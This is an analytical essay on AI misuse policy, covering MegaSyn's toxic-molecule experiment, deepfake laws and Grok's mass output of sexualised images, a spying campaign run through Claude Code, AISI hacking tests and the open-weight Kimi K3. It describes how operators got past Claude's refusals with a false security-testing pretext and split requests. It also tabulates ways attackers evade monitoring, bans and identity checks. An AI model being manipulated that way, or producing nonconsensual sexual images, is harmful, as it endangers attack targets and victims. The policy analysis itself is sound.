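In a 2021 experiment, the drug-discovery program MegaSyn proposed some 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic, which raised the question of whether AI had made such controls obsolete. Its owner, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, ran the experiment for a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory that studies chemical and biological threats. The output included VX and other known nerve agents that the researchers had not given the program as examples, which suggests that its predictions had some value. But the researchers made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is untested.

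A poisoner would gain little from the list alone, because enough lethal chemicals are already known and the hard part is turning one into an attack. Aum had money, chemists and its own factory, and still struggled to do this. Language models released since 2021 can discuss that part too, so a model's refusal matters more now than it did then. But an attacker with good advice would still need to obtain any controlled chemical involved.

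The experiment is a greater threat to the Convention's lists. Diplomats took 20 months after Salisbury to agree on one set of additions, so they can't keep up by naming poisons individually if a program can propose thousands of unlisted ones in a few hours. The purpose test covers all of these poisons from the start. Controls on ingredients will also probably stay useful longer than lists of finished poisons, because a new molecule may still need a familiar precursor.

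Someone without a laboratory could try to hire a company to do the work. The researchers warned in their 2022 paper that hundreds of firms make chemicals to order and that few checks would stop them from making a new and extremely toxic one. Many sellers of synthetic DNA already screen orders for dangerous sequences. Chemical suppliers that only check orders against a list of known weapons would miss a new molecule, so they also have to ask what the customer wants it for.

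## Laws against sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or having sex. The threat of punishment should deter people who make them better than it deters bombers and poisoners. The victim can recognise herself and go to the police, and the offender is often an ex-boyfriend or a classmate who lives nearby and whose future a conviction could damage. A court can't undo the humiliation, but a deepfake that the law fails to deter does far less harm than an attack that kills thousands of people.

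Lawmakers also had some experience with similar laws. American states began to outlaw sharing intimate images without consent more than a decade ago, and in 2022 Congress gave victims a right to sue in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the main federal law, the Take It Down Act, on 19 May 2025. Pressure for it had grown after high school students targeted their classmates with "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Elliston Berry, one of the victims who testified to Congress, was 14 when a classmate did this to her.

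The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that she did not consent and that the publisher meant to harm her or did harm her. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, as Peter Beck explains in the legal newsletter Court Watch.

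The offence covers publishing an image or threatening to publish one, but not making one and keeping it. The image must show nudity, a sexual act or sexual fluids, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini usually isn't covered.

The other half of the Act applies to websites and apps where people post content. Since 19 May 2026, these platforms have had to give victims a way to request removal, and to delete an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Platforms must also delete any identical copies they know of (FTC, 2026). Platforms risk a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

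This duty goes further than a misuse rule because it binds companies that had no part in making the image. But it isn't a capability rule, since it doesn't stop an image generator from producing another. The duty is much easier to enforce than the criminal offence. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the FTC can check a website for the required notice, and that a single complaint about an image left up after a valid request is enough to prove a violation.

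In May the FTC applied the removal duty to the tools themselves, warning 12 nudify sites by letter that they seemed to lack a clear removal process (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026). A site that added a removal form and answered every request within two days would apparently satisfy this part of the Act, and could still generate fake nude images of anyone whose photograph a customer uploaded.

The duty may also lead platforms to remove lawful images. A platform risks a large fine for leaving up an illegal image but no penalty for deleting a lawful one. Critics told CyberScoop that platforms will therefore delete almost anything that someone reports.

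### Three defendants and fourteen websites

James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed at least six women, was the first person convicted under the Act. One of the women thought he was a friend, but he was sending her real and AI-generated sexual images of herself from unknown numbers. The police questioned him two days after she reported the images, and he confessed. They arrested him on a municipal charge and served him with an order to stay away from her. Three months later, one of her colleagues began to receive the images.

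Beck dates Strahler's guilty plea to July 2026, but the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar had already welcomed it on 8 April in *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that must be for his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing child abuse images, because the deepfake offence against an adult carries at most two years.

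In some ways this was an ideal case for a misuse rule, because the offender lived nearby, the victim complained and the police found him at once. But neither the arrest nor the order stopped him. Restricting any one tool would probably not have stopped him either, since he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had used over 100 models on the web.

By July federal prosecutors had charged two other people under the Act. One is a 51-year-old from New Jersey whose alleged deepfakes of politicians and actresses drew at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him by matching his profile picture to his driving licence records. The other, a 20-year-old Texan, allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women. One album was allegedly based on graduation pictures from a school yearbook. Beck thinks the Act is useful against such prolific offenders, but doubts that it will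 stop an ex-boyfriend or a classmate from making a single fake.

Prosecutors have also targeted the websites. In June the Department of Justice seized CFAKE.com and a sister site after a tip from the Italian authorities, and French police arrested a man in Nice who had allegedly helped run them. The Manhattan district attorney then seized 12 more sites. Cole (2026) reported in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that these 12 had shown the likenesses of 1,200 people. Experience with chemical controls gives some reason to prefer this approach, since closing a rogue supplier usually did more than arresting dealers, at least for some months.

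Nobody has a reliable count of sexual deepfakes, or of the images platforms have removed under the Act. In September the FTC was still asking victims to submit complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The best figures on the scale of the problem cover only one chatbot over a few days.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, where users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to remove her clothes. Grok often posted the altered picture publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surged.

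Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They had AI models sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implied about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, so the group estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

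These figures count sexualised images, not crimes. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group did not look at users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. The total also includes images of people in swimwear and underwear, and some users, including Musk, asked for pictures of themselves. But even if only one in 20 of the 1.8 million images was illegal, Grok published 90,000 illegal images in nine days. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, once one of the largest sites for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

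Publishing a sexual deepfake had been a federal crime for seven months by then. X also warned, in a statement quoted by TechSpot, that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. Neither the law nor the warning prevented the flood of deepfakes, and Beck's account does not link any of the three federal defendants to it.

Becker's condition suggests why. Suppose the 90,000 illegal images came from 9,000 users and prosecutors convicted three of those users. Each user's chance of conviction would be one in 3,000, so even if everyone convicted got the maximum two-year sentence, the expected punishment would be about six hours in prison. With 300 convictions, it would be about 24 days, which might well deter someone who only wanted to amuse his friends.

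Prosecutors would also have had legal difficulties. Many of the pictures were not explicit enough for the Take It Down Act, and a user could argue that Grok had published the image, since it appeared on Grok's account. The British government responded by bringing its own deepfake offence into force (Sun 2026, *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*). That offence avoids the second problem because it covers creating an intimate image or asking for one, even if nobody publishes it.

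In July, xAI itself began suing users. One had already been arrested for exploiting minors. The company alleges that such users evaded Grok's safeguards.

### What changed when X restricted the tool

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

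Some users would have lost interest anyway, so the restrictions didn't cause the whole fall. Still, one company changed the behaviour of a very large number of people in about two weeks, without having to identify any of them. It could do this because Grok is a hosted model and X controlled the account that posted the pictures.

The restrictions had large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent.

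Laws against the images also influenced Grok's design. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X promised Grok would stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing in places where such images are illegal. A country without such a law could therefore get weaker protection from the same software.

Regulators moved more slowly than the company. On 12 January, Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected its users, including children, from it (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Nine months later, Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law, but the case was still open. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom also can't investigate the standalone Grok service for generating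 illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that.

Elsewhere, regulators often used older laws. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that X and xAI had violated privacy law. Brazilian authorities recommended changes to X and concluded in February that the company had not done enough. Sun thinks countries now broadly agree on what to forbid but not on which regulator can make a resistant company comply.

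### Banning nudification tools

Some governments want to ban the tools themselves. The British government announced in December 2025, before the Grok episode, that it would criminalize creating or supplying tools designed to undress people in photographs. After the episode, the European Commission considered banning nudification apps under the AI Act, according to Sun.

A ban on tools designed for nudification is easy to justify. Nearly everyone who uses such a tool on a stranger's photograph is misusing it, so even a blunt ban scores well on Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff. But it would not clearly cover a general image editor such as Grok, which people also use to restore old family photographs. A broader law could ban any AI system that makes intimate images of real people without their consent, unless it has effective safeguards. This law would apply to Grok, whose legality would then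 depend on how well its filters work.

Pressure on suppliers can work without a ban. Three nudification services withdrew from Australia in June 2026 as the country's online safety regulator pressed them. In July, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores. Apple and Google control most of the trade in phone apps, so removing an app from their stores can sharply limit its reach, but nudify websites don't need an app store.

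Minnesota went furthest, with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original did not show. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law violates free speech. A district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. But an appeals court put it on hold on 2 October while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

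Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI but thinks the company is right about the law. He compares the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow. The older law applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent when they knew or should have known that the subject expected privacy, and it had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment and scientific research.

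A tool ban can hardly apply these limits. A court can ask the woman in the picture whether she agreed, but an image generator has only the picture and the user's word. A developer facing a $500,000 penalty will therefore block everyone, including an adult who wants a nude portrait based on her own holiday photograph. American courts don't simply weigh that loss against the harm, though it seems small in comparison. A state that restricts speech because of its content must normally show that no less restrictive measure would work, and a law against publishing the images is an obvious alternative.

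### Why intent is hard to prove in Texas

Texas law protects developers much better. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing illegal sexual deepfakes or child abuse images. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Under the Act, a developer is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way.

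If an app advertises that it can "undress any girl", the ad is evidence of what the app was built for. The standard is nearly impossible to meet for a general model. xAI's Grok writes code and answers questions about the news, so producing deepfakes can't be the company's only aim. xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, which shows that it wanted Grok to make sexual images. But sexual images of consenting or imaginary adults are mostly legal, and the state would have to prove that xAI built the system solely to make illegal ones.

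Knowledge would be easier to prove than intent. By 5 January women were publicly telling X to delete the pictures. A law against knowingly failing to act on widespread abuse could have applied to xAI within days, but it would also give companies a reason not to look for abuse.

| Law | Who can break it | What the authorities must show |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, criminal offence | Whoever publishes the image | Knowing publication without consent, with harm or the aim of harm |
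| Take It Down Act, removal duty | A platform | The image stayed up for more than 48 hours after a valid request |
| Texas AI law | A developer or distributor | The sole intent was to produce illegal images |
| Minnesota's ban, on hold | A website or software maker | The tool let a user create a realistic nude from a real person's photograph |

### How many state bills target uses

*Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of state AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, found that roughly three-quarters deal with what people and organisations do with AI rather than how developers design, train or test models. The centre concludes that Congress could take over the rules for models and leave most state laws in place.

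Not all of the three-quarters are misuse rules, because the category also includes duties on organisations that use AI without harming anyone. The centre adds that a bill's label can mislead. If a state outlaws fraud but makes developers share liability with every fraudster, developers will have to redesign their models to avoid being sued. Minnesota's ban works in much the same way, because a company can comply only by changing what its software will produce. The Texas law has the opposite mismatch, because it is addressed to developers but its intent test lets almost all of them ignore it.

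### More time and more prosecutors

Supporters of misuse rules can fairly answer that these laws are very new. A judge first sentenced someone under the Take It Down Act in September 2026, and other offenders might hear about the 15-year prison term. The removal duty did not apply during the Grok episode. More funding would also help enforcement. Reed Smith reports that the FTC has been hiring staff to enforce the Act, and a16z's plan to train and fund prosecutors would raise the chance of conviction, which is now the weakest part of the deterrent. But experts interviewed for Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that these cases are getting harder to prosecute.

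Even a well-funded removal system would struggle to keep up with a case like Grok in January, when the chatbot was posting 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, it could post another 400,000 before the first 48-hour deadline passed, and each victim would have to find and report the images of herself. Of the measures discussed here, only a filter on the tool can block images as fast as the tool makes them.

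But filters only work where someone is willing to maintain them. People can make deepfakes with image models they have downloaded, and some nudify sites operate from countries where American prosecutors can't reach the owners. To catch someone who uses his own copy of a model, the police still need evidence that leads to him and a victim who comes forward, as they did in Ohio.

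## Cyberattacks carried out with company-hosted AI models

Hacking is a crime in nearly every country, and the United States has punished it since the 1980s. The maker of a sexual deepfake often lives near the victim, but a hacker can work from another continent, sometimes for a government. Cyberattacks therefore show what misuse rules achieve when the police can rarely reach the offender. But if the hacker uses a hosted model, the company that runs it may be able to see the attack and cut it off.

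### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic discovered that spies were using its model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

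The operators wrote software that split each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude explored the targets' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps, such as moving from looking around to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes.

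Anthropic estimates from the volume and timing of the requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The requests peaked at several per second, far too fast for a person at a keyboard. Ars Technica reported that some outside researchers doubted the figure, and Anthropic published no technical traces that other companies could use to check it. Claude sometimes reported stolen logins that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

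Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, which is a real and lawful job. Each request also looked harmless by itself. The scale and persistence of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring.

Over the next ten days Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. It also improved its classifiers, programs that screen requests for signs of hacking. By then some of the break-ins had succeeded, and the group seems to have handed its access to other teams. The warnings may have mattered more than the bans, because closing an account does not remove a spy who is already inside a network.

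The company's report mentions no arrests or charges. If the company is right about who was responsible, a trial is unlikely, because China does not extradite its own citizens. American prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking in 2014, and none has appeared in an American court. Charges can still lead to an arrest if a suspect travels abroad. In July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom the United States accuses of hacking for Chinese state security, after he flew to Milan.

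### Eight hundred banned accounts

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It found them through automated safeguards and its investigators. About two thirds of the account holders had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

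Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Among them, CyberScoop highlighted a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. According to CyberScoop, AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

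The ShinyHunters case also shows the limits of arrests. In June 2025, French police arrested several people accused of running a forum for stolen data, including one who allegedly used the ShinyHunters name. Affiliates kept carrying out breaches anyway, much as new drug dealers replace arrested ones.

These reports cover only the misuse that Anthropic detected on its own models. A rise in bans could mean more hacking or better detection, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

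### Three arrests per thousand incidents

Nobody knows exactly how often hackers get caught, partly because many victims never go to the police. The best-known estimate comes from Third Way, an American think tank, which calculated in 2018 that the authorities made about three arrests for every 1,000 cyber incidents reported to the FBI. Allowing for unreported incidents, it estimated that the rate was closer to one arrest per 2,000 incidents. By comparison, American police at the time solved about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes.

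The estimate is old and rough. Complaints to the FBI include many ordinary online scams, and one arrest can resolve hundreds of complaints. But even if the true rate were several times higher, it would still be very low.

A hacker who would pay $500,000 to stay out of prison faces an expected punishment of $1,500 per attack if the chance of arrest is three in 1,000, and $250 if it is one in 2,000. This generously assumes that every arrest ends in a conviction. Under Becker's condition for deterrence, the chance of conviction would have to rise to 4% to deter him from a $20,000 theft, about 13 times Third Way's higher figure.

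The risk of arrest adds up for someone who keeps hacking. If each attack carries a 0.3% chance of arrest, a hacker who carries out 100 attacks has about a 26% chance of being arrested at least once. That might well deter a student in Ohio with a career to lose. But 0.3% is an average, and the risk varies widely between countries. A hacker whose own government protects him can carry out thousands of attacks without much fear of arrest.

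Bans reach many more people than arrests do. Anthropic banned 832 account holders. If police arrested people like them at a rate of three in every 1,000, only two or three of the 832 would be arrested. But a ban is a mild penalty, and someone who can open a new account under another name loses little.

### The Binance theft

On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole roughly $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean operation that it also blames for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hacks (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

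American criminal law has almost no power over North Korean hackers. They work for a government that won't extradite them and that spends the money they bring in on its weapons programmes, and they are probably in more danger if they refuse the work than if they do it.

The authorities had more success freezing the stolen money. The Secret Service said it worked with cryptocurrency companies within minutes of the attack to freeze stolen coins, and security experts put the frozen amount at about $3 billion. Freezing coins reduces the offender's gain in the deterrence condition, so it can deter attacks even when nobody expects to catch the offender. But the haul was still very large, at about $3.3 billion, and several trading platforms said they could not block anyone because of how they were designed.

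The thieves may not bear the loss from frozen coins. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then carry the risk. If freezes are frequent, the launderers should pay less for the next batch. Launderers who travel or keep money abroad are also easier to arrest than the hackers.

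Restrictions on AI models would probably not have prevented the theft either. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal went through the known steps, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused login details, and said, "None of it required a model." The only new element was the attackers' use of one of Binance's internal AI tools while moving to two more engineers' computers.

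Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, took a different view, telling Yahoo Finance that AI is "just making hacking so much easier now" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). He may be right about hacking in general, since AI can make a method faster or cheaper even when the method doesn't need it. But in that remark he doesn't identify a step in this theft that depended on AI, and Segal's list is more specific.

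### A break-in for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December two OpenAI models could reliably break into a much harder simulated network.

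AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built the network with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had to take administrative control of the part that held the fictional company's research, without being told how. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools.

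GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, but 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

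Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out several reasons for caution:

- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A wrongly configured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the computers that faced the internet.
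- AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real companies.
- OpenAI's safeguards were off.

The setup error is the most problematic of these, because it removed a stage a real attacker would have to complete. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the error alone did not make the task easy. AISI also noted that the models might do better with a bigger budget or a human guiding them.

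Cheaper attacks weaken deterrence even if policing stays equally effective. Suppose a company's data would sell for $10,000 and a skilled intruder would charge $20,000 to steal it. The theft would lose money, so no law is needed to prevent it. If the intrusion cost $168 instead, the thief would make more than $9,800. With a 0.3% chance of conviction, deterring him would take a punishment he would pay about $3.3 million to avoid.

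That assumes he can use the model without its safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't. So the AISI result is best read as a measure of how much now depends on those safeguards.

A developer also can't easily leave hacking ability out of a model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees this ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A law banning models that have it might also ban the best programming assistants. Limiting who can use that ability, and for what, looks more practical.

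### What a provider can do that a court can't

Unlike a shop that has sold a hammer, a company that hosts an AI model can monitor how customers use it and withdraw their access. It has several ways of doing so, and each makes up for weaknesses in the others.

| Measure | When it applies | How an attacker might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | At each request | Invent a lawful purpose, or split the plan into harmless-looking parts |
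| Logging and monitoring | While the work is going on | Make the traffic look like ordinary programming |
| Account bans | After the company detects misuse | Open another account |
| Identity checks | Before someone gets access | Borrow an identity, or buy access from a reseller |
| Staged access | Before general release | Wait, or use a rival's model |

The spies who used Claude got past the first measure by lying about their employer, and the model had no way of checking. A provider could have asked for proof. OpenAI does something like this in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, introduced in February 2026, which asks people to verify their identity before they do sensitive security work. Identity checks also make bans harder to evade, because an offender can't simply come back with a new email address.

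Logs help a provider distinguish attacks from legitimate work when individual requests are ambiguous. A request to test a password may come from a hacker or from someone doing maintenance, and a model can't tell which from that request alone. A company that sees thousands of such requests aimed at 30 organisations in several countries has much better evidence. It can also preserve the logs for investigators, who would otherwise have little evidence if the attacker had wiped his own tools. The drawback is that the provider also monitors its innocent customers.

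Staged access gives defenders a head start. Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which make or maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI said before releasing Astra that it had stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its policy. That level includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

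An AI provider can stop a customer before he has harmed anyone, even if he is unidentified and in a country with no extradition treaty. A prosecutor cannot, because a court acts on evidence of a crime, usually months later, and needs the defendant or his property within reach.

### Models that find flaws for both sides

The main objection to restricting these models is that defenders need them. Looking for a flaw involves much the same work whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic made this argument in its report on the Chinese campaign, and said its investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the conclusion, but others have found the models useful too.

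Geller (2026) reported in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that AI had found many flaws in internet-connected devices, including some relevant to critical infrastructure. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how Britain's government is testing leading models for its own defence. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in a speech that maintainers of Linux, the operating system on which much of the internet runs, had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its core in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

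Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, became public in October 2026. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found both in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. The case is evidence that such models can help both defenders and attackers find flaws. If the providers had refused all requests to look for vulnerabilities, these two might have stayed in place until a criminal found them.

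But word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. Many people feared that attackers with AI would work out how to exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes. According to TechTarget, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

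The fear was reasonable, because a fix protects only the sites that install it and also reveals the flaw to attackers. Even when defenders find a flaw first, attackers may exploit it before every site is repaired. If half of the remaining vulnerable sites update every three days and attackers need ten days to build a working attack, about 10% of the sites are still exposed when the attack is ready. If AI cuts the ten days to one, about 79% are.

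Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks AI currently favours attackers. He argued in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders can't yet use it as freely. His argument makes sense because a criminal can use an AI agent to attack a hospital without worrying about what it breaks, but the hospital's technicians have to keep the machines running. The attackers' advantage could shrink as organisations learn to trust automated repairs. Until then, giving defenders earlier access to AI models is a sensible way to offset it.

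### Private capability rules

An account ban resembles a misuse rule because the company punishes a customer for what they did. Refusals, identity checks and staged access are more like capability rules, though most are company policies, not laws.

Supporters of misuse rules can take some encouragement from this. Anthropic closed the spies' accounts without needing a law against capable models, and companies have their own reasons to keep criminals out, such as protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits. They can also change a filter within hours, whereas amending a statute may take years.

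But a law that covers only misuse would not require other companies to do the same. A provider that asks for identification and refuses doubtful requests will lose some customers to one that doesn't, and attackers need only find the most permissive service with a good enough model. Company rules can also be unfair and hard to challenge. An independent researcher may fail a check that a large security firm passes, and have no court to appeal to.

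There are signs that attackers are already bypassing the careful providers. In September and early November, NCSC officials had not seen cyberattacks rise in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using software originally made for testing defences to exploit familiar weaknesses.

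The NCSC said they combined this software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. A reseller who opens accounts and sells them gets around identity checks, much as smurfing got around limits on cold tablets. Providers can look for signs that many customers are using one account and ban the reseller, but they can't cut off users of an open model this way because there is no account to close.

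## Kimi K3 and other open-weight models

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model up to that time. Breaking into a network with K3 is as illegal as breaking in with any other tool, but Moonshot can't see or stop a hacker who has his own copy.

### Eleven days on Moonshot's own servers

Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July as a hosted model, available only through the company's apps, website and programming interface. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that it published them that day, eleven days after the launch.

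Moonshot had a commercial reason to give the weights away. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own computers and spread it much further than Moonshot could.

The launch announcement gives dozens of scores for coding, research and office work. It also lists some limitations, including that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. But neither the announcement nor the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, reports any test of how much the model could help an attacker. The card's one hint comes from Moonshot's coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks. The card reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 14 of the 80 tasks or passed them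 to a fallback, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so with ten. It gives no such count for K3.

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 for misuse while Moonshot was still hosting it. They published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The testers asked K3 to develop working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target's computer. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

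They also gave K3 ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack once. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence for that rate, though, because the true rate could also be below 1% or above 40%. The network had no active defenders, and K3 started with a foothold inside it.

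K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, which was a reason to fix them before publishing the model. The tests also gave Moonshot an argument for publishing, since better models already existed, and it published on schedule.

After Moonshot released K3's weights, it lost most of its control over how people use the model. It can still log and refuse its own customers' requests and ban those customers, but it has no such control over people who run their own copies. It can release a better version, but it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded or make anyone replace them. People who have a model's weights can often remove the refusals it was trained to make.

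Running K3 is still expensive. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot stores in about four bits each, take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips. Few criminals own such a system, but they can rent one or use a company that hosts K3. A careful host could watch for attacks much as Anthropic does, but attackers would look for the least careful host.

### How far behind open models are

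AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two open models released before K3 were four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI measures the gap by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. If the gap were ten years, defenders would already have mostly solved the security problems that open models raise.

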